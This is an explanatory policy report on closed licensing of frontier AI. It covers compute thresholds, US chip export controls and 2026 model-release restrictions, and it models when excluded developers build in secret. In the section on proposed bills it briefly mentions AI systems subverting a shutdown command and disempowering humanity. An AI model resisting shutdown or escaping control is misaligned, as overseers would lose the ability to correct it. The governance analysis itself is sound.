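# Closed licensing of frontier AI and the incentive to develop it in secret

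## What a closed licensing regime is and whom it shuts out

A closed licensing regime for AI is a set of rules that allows only a small approved group to build the most capable systems or buy the chips they require. Everyone else needs permission and has no dependable way to get it. No country or treaty body runs a full regime. Parts of one exist, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022, and researchers and legislators have proposed others. Most claims about how excluded developers would behave therefore rest on formal models or on analogies, above all with nuclear weapons, and only some rest on the observed behavior of AI developers.

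### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. This definition follows the commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several rival definitions and concludes that the field has not agreed on any. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that could threaten public safety.

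On any of these readings, a system that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary in two years, which is why *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold. Regulators have a harder time doing without one, because a rule about training needs a threshold that someone can check beforehand. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Governments have mostly defined the threshold in terms of compute.

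Compute is the chips and running time used to train or run AI. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOPS, with a final capital S, usually means operations per second. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), hardware that sustains one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. At a steady one petaFLOPS, training GPT-4 would have taken more than 600 years. Developers finish such training in months by running thousands of chips side by side, so frontier training has needed large, expensive and fairly conspicuous buildings. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, one being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Belfield says that by 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

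### What a licence can cover

A licence is official permission without which the law forbids a stated activity. For AI that activity could be buying chips, training a model, releasing it or using it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, illustrates the first three with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would then apply for one to train a model there, and for another to put the finished model in front of customers. Controls on use come later still, and they need not involve the developer's conduct at all: US export restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models for almost three weeks in June 2026, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

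Anderljung and colleagues doubt that regulating AI mainly at the point of release, as drugs are regulated, would be enough if models could cause harm on a large scale. Someone may steal a model before its release, the developer may already be using it internally, and some models are never meant for wide release. Regulators in other fields already step in earlier. The United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft, and it makes most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens register and submit to inspection.

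The stage at which the law requires a license determines what an unlicensed company would have to hide. If only release requires a license, a company that trains a very capable model and keeps it in house has broken no rule and has no legal reason to conceal anything. If training requires a license, the same company has an illegal project in a data centre. If chips require a license, the first offence may be a purchase, and the seller keeps records.

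### Open licences and closed tiers

A tiered regime sorts actors into classes with different rights to develop or obtain advanced AI. A tier is closed if there is no published way to enter it, or if insiders or a government can admit or refuse applicants at their discretion.

For most licences, the standards are public and an applicant who meets them can expect to be approved. Banks, power stations and drug makers all need official permission, and regulators turn some of them down, but a rejected applicant knows what it has to fix. A company outside a closed tier may have nothing to fix, because it could match every safety practice of the licensed companies and still be excluded for which company it is or which country it is in.

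A licensing regime that is open on paper can be closed in practice if a licence costs so much to obtain that only a few firms hold one. Senator Josh Hawley, who supported licensing, told Axios in 2023 that he did not want a "hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with". Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants for much the same reason. But most people could not afford the hardware even with a licence. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university group or start-up can raise. From here on, "excluded actor" means a state, company or group that the regime keeps out, not one that simply cannot afford to try.

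### Four kinds of excluded actor

Rival states have the strongest reasons to develop frontier AI without a license and the most resources to do it. China is the obvious example, since American chip controls aim mainly to limit its access to high-end chips. A government in that position sees its rival's lead as a security threat and is unlikely to trust a licensing body that the rival set up. It also has intelligence services, public money, and territory that foreign inspectors cannot enter without its consent. Belfield argues that chip restrictions encourage such a state to smuggle chips, find methods that need less compute, and build its own chip industry.

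Allied states without a frontier developer may agree with the restriction and still suffer from it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders will themselves need the capabilities used to justify restriction, such as finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and will need them under their own control. Its remedy is partly privileged access for bodies such as national cyber security agencies. This does more to provide access than control, since whoever grants access can usually withdraw it. Belfield also expects friction with large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These governments have more to lose than a rival does if they are caught cheating, because they depend on the same suppliers for chips and often for defence.

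Companies under the regulator's own jurisdiction want revenue, and the state can fine them, audit them, protect employees who report them, and revoke permissions they hold for other business. Many rent their computing power from a handful of cloud providers, which know roughly how much they use. Belfield thought in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. A project therefore looks considerably harder to hide at home than abroad.

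Small or criminal groups mostly cannot train a frontier model, whether or not the law allows it. Their realistic routes are theft and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Theft is plausible. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, the level that should stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. A criminal group hides its work anyway, so a closed tier does little to change its incentive for secrecy. A small lawful laboratory, however, may have worked openly until the rules changed.

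### What an excluded actor can do

A developer without a license can comply, for example by staying below the compute threshold, buying access to a licensed company's model, or giving up frontier development.

An actor shut out of the regime can still develop AI openly, which here means building it without permission and without hiding the work. The model itself need not be published. For example, a state that announces a national AI programme in defiance of a treaty is developing openly, even if it keeps every parameter of the model classified.

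Or it can develop covertly, hiding the project, or its true level, from those who enforce the rules. A project at a declared data centre is also covert if it reports a modest training run and carries out a much bigger one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that some actors would try to continue in secret under an international agreement. It catalogues 28 mechanisms for verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another keeps the rules. One group of these mechanisms specifically targets covert projects.

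Moving abroad and waiting are variants of these three. A company can relocate to a country with laxer rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", after "tax haven". He doubts that chip-producing states would keep supplying one. A company can also wait for better methods to bring a given capability within reach of smaller clusters, though by then the frontier will have moved on. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime in which states would ban training above a compute threshold and also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI or into training spread across scattered sites. Such a rule would stop people waiting for methods that need less compute, but a research idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

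### Where the proposals came from

On 16 May 2023, about two months after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also said that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would not go well. He was defending OpenAI's practice of gradual release, not discussing how licensing might affect developers' behaviour. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, did not think a new agency was necessary and would go no further than "potentially" licensing some tools.

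Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper the same year, with contributors who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed everything in it. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option among several, after voluntary certification and enforcement by a supervisory authority, and thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities. They thought that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

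In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a legislative framework for AI. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, called it the first comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. Domestic companies could hold a licence if they maintained programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), also calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries.

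Congress enacted none of this. By May 2025, Altman was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). But a bill before Congress in late 2026 would require a federal permit to work on advanced AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

Belfield's proposal operates between states and borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits what nuclear material can be exported to states that do not accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He argues that this threat has force because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile and because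 many steps in making them depend on one to three companies. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

That tier is not closed on paper, because a state that comes into compliance can have its status reviewed. Belfield presents this as an improvement on the chip controls China already faced. But the participating states would do the reviewing, and he thought an agency made up of US allies, without China, was the more likely outcome. How closed the arrangement would be in practice depends on whether a state outside the alliance could ever pass that review. He also says the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread across sites make large concentrations of chips less necessary.

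### The dispute over restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that it limits the number of dangerous projects, because fewer actors can get the chips to train the models and inspectors have fewer places to watch. Critics answer that it drives some of the remaining projects into secrecy. In 2023, opponents of licensing such as Stability AI talked mostly about competition and open-source research, whereas the secrecy objection comes up more in arguments about non-proliferation. Belfield concedes part of it, since the first drawback he names is that his regime would encourage circumvention. He replies that the existing chip controls already create the same incentive, and that most assessments available in 2024 found that little diversion of chips had resulted.

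Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree. Suppose ten actors would train frontier models in plain view without a licensing regime, but under one, three hold licences, five give up, and two continue in secret. The regime halves the number of projects but creates two hidden ones. If a hidden project is no more dangerous than a visible one, the total risk also halves. If it is more than three and a half times as dangerous, the total risk rises, unless licensing makes the three approved projects safer.

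The multiplier could plausibly be large. Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about, and they may have little time to react once they find out. The response window runs from the start of a secret advance until it is too late to respond. If rivals miss it, the result is a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit that nobody answers in time. But secrecy may also slow a project so much that it never gets near the frontier. The disagreement is about how many excluded actors would continue in secret rather than give up, and how far they would get before someone noticed.

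## How current and proposed rules decide who may build frontier AI

Almost every rule that comes close to a closed licensing regime for AI is American. Most of these rules cover chips, and the US government began restricting finished models only in June 2026. No federal law yet requires a company to ask permission before training a model, though two members of Congress have proposed something close to that.

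### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to writing a full tiered regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, under the full title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but it exempted some buyers and rationed chips to others, depending on where they were based.

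The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, most notably China. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) puts the total at 25 destinations. The bureau presumed that it would refuse any application from these places, or from a company headquartered in one of them with a data centre elsewhere. Every other country, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, was in the middle tier.

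The bureau rationed chips to middle-tier countries by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. Each country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch conversion of 12 million TPP to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, so each country's allocation was roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could get its allocation doubled by giving Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips, but this did not move its country into the top tier.

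A company in the middle tier could get more chips than its country's ration if the bureau approved it as a "validated end user". The application covered its security measures and its ties to governments and armed forces in embargoed countries. An approved company's ceiling in any one country rose from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these ceilings about twelve months behind its estimate of the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. By design, a company in Warsaw or Mumbai could therefore pass every security check and still trail the frontier by a year.

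Companies in top-tier countries also faced limits if they wanted a single approval to build data centres around the world. They could place at most a quarter of their computing power in countries outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one of those countries. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The rule also contained the first US export controls on model weights, a model's trained parameters. Developers needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The bureau exempted open-weight models and placed no new restriction on remote use. A firm in Singapore could therefore have used a frontier model remotely even if it could not hold a copy of the weights.

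The bureau designed the rules partly to learn where advanced chips were, who had them and what they were for. Licence applicants had to attach a purchase order, exporters had to report all but the smallest sales to small buyers exempt from licensing, and companies with worldwide approval had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre.

None of this came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had only begun to withdraw it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also treats the announcement of non-enforcement as a rule, which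 Commerce should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that they might be liable for sales made before the formal rescission, since the government has five years to bring a case. That rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, though people often date it to the May 2025 announcement. No middle-tier country ever had to stay within its ration, so there is no record of how such countries respond to one.

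### The chip controls that remain

The older controls stayed in force throughout. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, and in 2023 the bureau extended the requirement to more countries and to companies based in embargoed ones, wherever they operate. The retreat from the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the requirement still covered those companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers the guidance that settled the question by confirming that exporters need a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, just as they do for its parent.

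The bottom tier has become slightly less closed for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions include a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must show that Chinese orders will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties do not get remote access to the chips. The buyer can meet the screening condition but has no control over the other two, so it cannot secure approval by its own good conduct.

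Early in 2026 Commerce considered a more general scheme. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the department confirmed it might require foreign buyers of large numbers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. Buyers would have qualified by investing rather than by adopting security measures. The department withdrew the draft. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai nonetheless saw a move toward global licensing centred on Washington, in which a country might need White House approval to train a frontier model. This goes further than any rule the United States has adopted, though it fairly describes what the Diffusion Rule would have meant for the middle tier.

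The department did adopt a rule on renting chips in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy chips had been able to rent them in data centres in third countries. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by splitting the capacity between sites, because the bureau adds up data centres that work as one. If the data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew.

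The threshold is low by frontier standards. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at full speed for a year would reach about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and chips in real training runs perform well below their theoretical maximum.

Chip controls already cover about 40 countries, and the bureau will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that chips will be passed on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt there, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except for deals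 among companies that Washington has approved beforehand. Israel is a close partner, but Holland & Knight point out that its chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the rule, a data centre also needs permission if it starts renting chips it already owns to a restricted company. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. It is unclear whether the bureau has the power to do all this. WilmerHale observe that the bureau had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not go far enough. Public comment on the rule runs until 19 January 2027.

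In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that merely using certain Chinese-made chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, might violate US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists the possible penalties as prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. Under that interpretation, a Chinese laboratory that trains on domestic hardware instead of Nvidia's may still be breaking US law, although the Chinese government is unlikely to enforce it.

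### Executive Order 14409 and the models of summer 2026

Until 2026 American restrictions applied to the inputs for frontier AI. That changed after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes how that idea was abandoned, with both the May draft and the order that President Trump signed on 2 June disclaiming any mandatory licensing.

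*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to test how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies. They may also give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners.

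The order's scheme is voluntary, and The Next Web reported that a company could decline without penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer stayed out. The order also sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes.

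Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The public lost access to both until about the end of the month. The controls were mandatory and relied on a different legal power from the order.

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order had called for, and declined to publish it.

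### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case that the United States already licenses frontier AI in practice. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the government decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. After the government took Anthropic's products off the market in June, other companies knew it could do the same to them, which made its requests hard to refuse. OpenAI held back its own model two weeks later.

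Section 3(c) of the order, however, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The think tank calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of that clause. The legal contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the clause limits only what section 3's voluntary framework authorises, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Commerce could therefore restrict Mythos under export-control law without breaching the order.

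The facts involve only two companies. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so the June controls may have been a response to that dispute as well as to what Mythos could do. The think tank concedes that another administration might have taken the same step. The claim that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic is an inference, and the company might have agreed anyway.

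Strictly speaking, Fable and Mythos were subject to a licence for almost three weeks. GPT-5.6 was not, because the law never forbade its release, but OpenAI still waited for approval and got it. "De facto licensing of release" seems a reasonable name for this, though it has been tested little, since none of these events involved a developer refusing such a request and launching its model anyway.

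Secrecy makes the arrangement more closed than its voluntary form suggests. The benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished, so a developer cannot work out in advance what would satisfy the government. In the think tank's example, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The think tank has no evidence that officials have done this. It asks Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court, and possibly a congressional override.

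### Bills and proposals

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict development itself through a permanent ban and a temporary pause, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill.

The ban covers both building and deploying "artificial superintelligence", a term with two definitions. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is so wide that a regulator who read it broadly might apply it to models that companies already sell. It also depends on what a system can do, which is hard to check before training.

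The pause would stop all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. Development could then resume under the agency's supervision. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities (such as subverting a command to shut down), and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

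A company that broke or circumvented either measure would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties would mainly deter people and companies within reach of American courts. For everyone else, the bill relies on diplomacy and export controls, so a rival state would face much the same pressure as it does now.

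Other proposals would give the government narrower powers. The Center for American Progress mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the questions that arose over the summer. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the federal government a power to block. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued for a standards body. Such a body can exclude developers only once a government or major customer requires its approval, and whether it then shuts out outsiders depends on whether they can see and take its tests.

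The bills will lapse if the present Congress does not enact them before it ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to start again in the next one. As of December 2026, the American rules in force are the chip controls and an executive framework that the public cannot read.

### The designs compared

| What is restricted | Who is left out | How one gets in | What a breach costs | What the regulator can see |
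|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced): exports of advanced chips and of the most advanced closed models' weights | Embargoed countries; most other countries above a ration | Companies: validated status, up to a ceiling. Governments: security assurances, for a doubled ration | Export-control penalties on paper, none in practice | Chip sales, buyers and data centre locations |
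| Chip controls (since 2022): exports of advanced chips | China, other embargoed countries, and their companies abroad | Case-by-case review for some chips to China since January 2026; otherwise mostly presumed refusal | Prison, fines, loss of export privileges | Declared buyers and uses |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026): chips for data centres that rent over 12 million TPP to restricted companies | The same companies, as cloud customers; many buyers in newly listed countries | Case-by-case licence; exemption for US-based recipients in five of the listed countries | As above; data centres may also lose future supplies | Who owns a data centre's customers; monthly reports from exempt recipients |
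| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026): early release of models that the NSA designates | Anyone not chosen as a trusted partner, until general release | Selection by developer and government, with no published criteria | Nothing on paper | The model, for up to 30 days before partners get it |
| Controls on Fable and Mythos (June 2026): access to two models | The public | A decision by Commerce to lift the controls | Export-control penalties | Whether the models are on offer, but not their use inside the company |
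| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed): building or deploying superintelligence, and all advanced development during a pause | Everyone | Superintelligence: no way in. Other advanced AI: agency review, once rules exist | Dissolution for companies, up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Frontier systems at every stage |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would make training itself an offence. The chip rules restrict development indirectly, by withholding the hardware. The measures of summer 2026 apply only to release, so an American company could train a model far more capable than Mythos and use it internally without breaking any of them.

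The chip controls are the most closed of the rules in force because they depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters. The Diffusion Rule was more open at the lower levels, where applicants had published steps to follow, and closed at the top. Any developer may take part in the executive framework, but nobody outside can tell what the government wants from it.

The proposed ban on superintelligence would let nobody in the United States build it, so it would create no privileged tier. An American company that obeyed the ban might still fall behind a foreign competitor, but not behind a licensed domestic one. The proposed pause would also treat all developers alike at first, but the agency would later have to decide which of them could resume, and the sponsors' summary gives no criteria for that decision. If the agency approved three large companies and kept everyone else waiting,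 the pause would have produced a closed tier.

The rules now in force also give no American agency a right to inspect a training run or a company's internal use of the resulting model. Before training, export officials can learn who bought a large number of chips and which building they went to. Later, the NSA can examine a model whose developer is ready to share it.

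## How an excluded actor chooses between complying, building openly and building in secret

No country runs a full closed regime for AI, so nobody can count how many excluded developers obey one and how many hide from it. Economists have a general method for analysing when someone will break a rule, and much of it goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker thought a theory of crime didn't need special accounts of the criminal mind. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources for something else.

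### Becker's calculation

Suppose an offence brings in Y, which counts satisfaction as well as money. The punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the chance of conviction is p. Becker writes the expected utility of the offence as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts income into utility. For someone who is neutral about risk, so that a gamble is worth exactly its average payoff, this comes down to Y − pf. A burglar who expects to take $1,000 and runs a one-in-ten risk of a $5,000 fine gains $500 on average. He will go ahead if honest work in the same hours would pay $400, and stay honest if it would pay $600. A government can therefore reduce burglary by catching more burglars, punishing them harder or improving what they can earn lawfully.

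The burglar in Becker's formula keeps his $1,000 even if convicted. An excluded AI developer could lose the capability as well as face a penalty, because a government that finds a forbidden AI project will try to shut it down. Unlike the burglar, the developer can also choose whether to break the rule openly or in secret.

### Payoffs for the three choices

The following decision model allows for both differences and assumes the developer is risk-neutral. Its numbers are invented, so only their relative sizes matter.

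Let V be the value of the capability, and L the loss if the enforcers' response succeeds, such as a fine, sanctions or a bombed data centre. Let r be the chance that a response to a known project succeeds. Let B be everything the developer gains by complying, from access to a licensed company's model to good relations with the government that issues the licences.

If the developer builds openly, the enforcers know about the project from the start. They stop it with probability r, and otherwise the developer gets V. Open development is worth

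(1 − r)V − rL

To stop a covert project, the enforcers must first discover it in time, which happens with probability d, and then respond successfully. The chance that they manage both is dr. But secrecy also destroys a share k of the capability's value, for instance because a company cannot sell a product it denies having. Covert development is worth

(1 − dr)(1 − k)V − drL

Subtracting the open payoff from the covert one shows that secrecy is the better of the two when

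r(1 − d)(V + L) > k(1 − dr)V

The left side is the expected gain from hiding. Hiding cuts the chance of being stopped from r to dr, a reduction of r(1 − d), and avoiding a stop is worth V + L because the developer keeps the capability and avoids the penalty. The right side is the expected loss. Hiding reduces V by a share k, but this matters only if the project survives, which has probability 1 − dr.

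If r is zero, the developer builds openly because hiding saves nothing. It also builds openly rather than covertly if d is 1, because secrecy then has a cost and gives no protection. B does not affect the choice between building openly and covertly, but it matters when the developer compares the better of the two with obeying the rule.

### Three cases

Let V be 10, L be 5, k be 0.3 and B be 2. The table varies only the two enforcement probabilities.

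| Enforcement | r | d | Open | Covert | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response, weak detection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 6.52 | 2 | Open |
| Strong response, weak detection | 0.8 | 0.4 | −2 | 3.16 | 2 | Covert |
| Strong response, better detection | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.28 | 2 | Comply |

With a weak response, hiding lowers the chance of being stopped from 10% to 4% but sacrifices three-tenths of the capability's value, so building openly is better. With a strong response and weak detection, building openly has a negative payoff, but a covert project has only a 32% chance of being stopped. Its expected payoff is 0.68 × 7, or 4.76, minus an expected penalty of 0.32 × 5, or 1.6, which equals 3.16. Better detection reduces this payoff to 0.28, making compliance the best choice.

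If enforcers discover 40% of secret projects in time (d = 0.4), the developer starts to prefer secrecy once the effectiveness of the response, r, passes about 0.29. At that point an open project is still worth 5.6, far more than compliance. Even if the response never failed, a covert project would be worth 2.2 and the developer would still choose it over complying. When r is 0.8, the developer complies only if enforcers discover more than about 52% of secret projects in time.

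Enforcers can still benefit from driving a project into secrecy. They stop one project in ten in the first row of the table and almost one in three in the second, while the surviving projects are worth less to their owners. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies nuclear proliferation, similarly argues in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that hiding a weapons programme makes it less efficient and gives other countries time to find it. The same article notes that North Korea's secret programme succeeded anyway. Enforcers also lose sight of the projects they fail to stop, which may make those projects more dangerous.

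### Heavier punishment

The table varies how often the response works, but a heavier penalty without better detection can also turn open projects into covert ones. If r is 0.25, d is 0.4 and L is 5, an open project is worth 6.25 and a covert one 5.8, so the developer builds openly. If L doubles to 10, the values fall to 5 and 5.3, so the developer builds in secret. The choice changes because an open project bears the extra penalty a quarter of the time and a covert one only a tenth of the time.

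A large enough penalty can make compliance the best choice even when detection is weak. If the response is strong, raising the penalty L from 5 to anything above 8.6 is enough. By the same logic, Becker reached the uncomfortable conclusion that, because police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch hardly any of them and punish those few very severely.

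He also noted that people with judicial experience generally think certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his framework, that would mean offenders enjoy risk. Certainty can matter more to an AI developer even if it doesn't enjoy risk, because after a successful response it loses the capability as well as suffering the penalty. In the case of strong response and weak detection, raising d by a tenth (from 0.4 to 0.44) lowers the covert payoff by 0.38, while raising L by a tenth lowers it by only 0.16.

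Offenders can also spend money to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when they do, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. The decision model shows roughly why. A heavier penalty makes the same concealment worth more, so d may fall as L rises. With r at 0.8, for example, lowering d by 0.1 gains a developer 0.96 if L is 5 and 1.36 if L is 10.

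Later theory qualifies this. In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais found that the maximum fine is still efficient under some conditions, but that harsher policy can lead to fewer arrests even as offenders commit more crimes. In a related model of price-fixing by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge customers by more rather than disband, but only where the authorities run a leniency programme. These models describe hypothetical offenders and don't test how AI developers respond to penalties.

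### How excluded actors differ

A rival state may value frontier AI very highly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers governments that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. Whether such a state builds in secret depends largely on r. If it has a strong military and its own chip industry, r is low because other countries have little chance of stopping it by force or sanctions, so it can build openly. A weaker rival faces a much higher r and has more reason to hide its work.

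Nuclear proliferation offers a partial analogy. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang distinguishes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. NDU Press (2024) describes his theory as a decision tree in which the strategy depends partly on a state's vulnerability to intervention and its protection by a superpower. Sprinting means building the weapon openly and as fast as possible, which suits a state with a low r. In sheltered pursuit, a powerful ally keeps r low for a state that would otherwise be vulnerable. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Israel as an example. A hedging state builds some of the technology but no weapon. For AI, hedging could mean obeying a limit while keeping chips and researchers ready, and B would then include the value of that option.

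Allied states have a larger B and a larger L than rivals because they depend on the states that supply them. With B at 4, an ally would comply even when the response is strong and detection is weak, where a covert project is worth 3.16. If a supplier withdraws access, B falls immediately.

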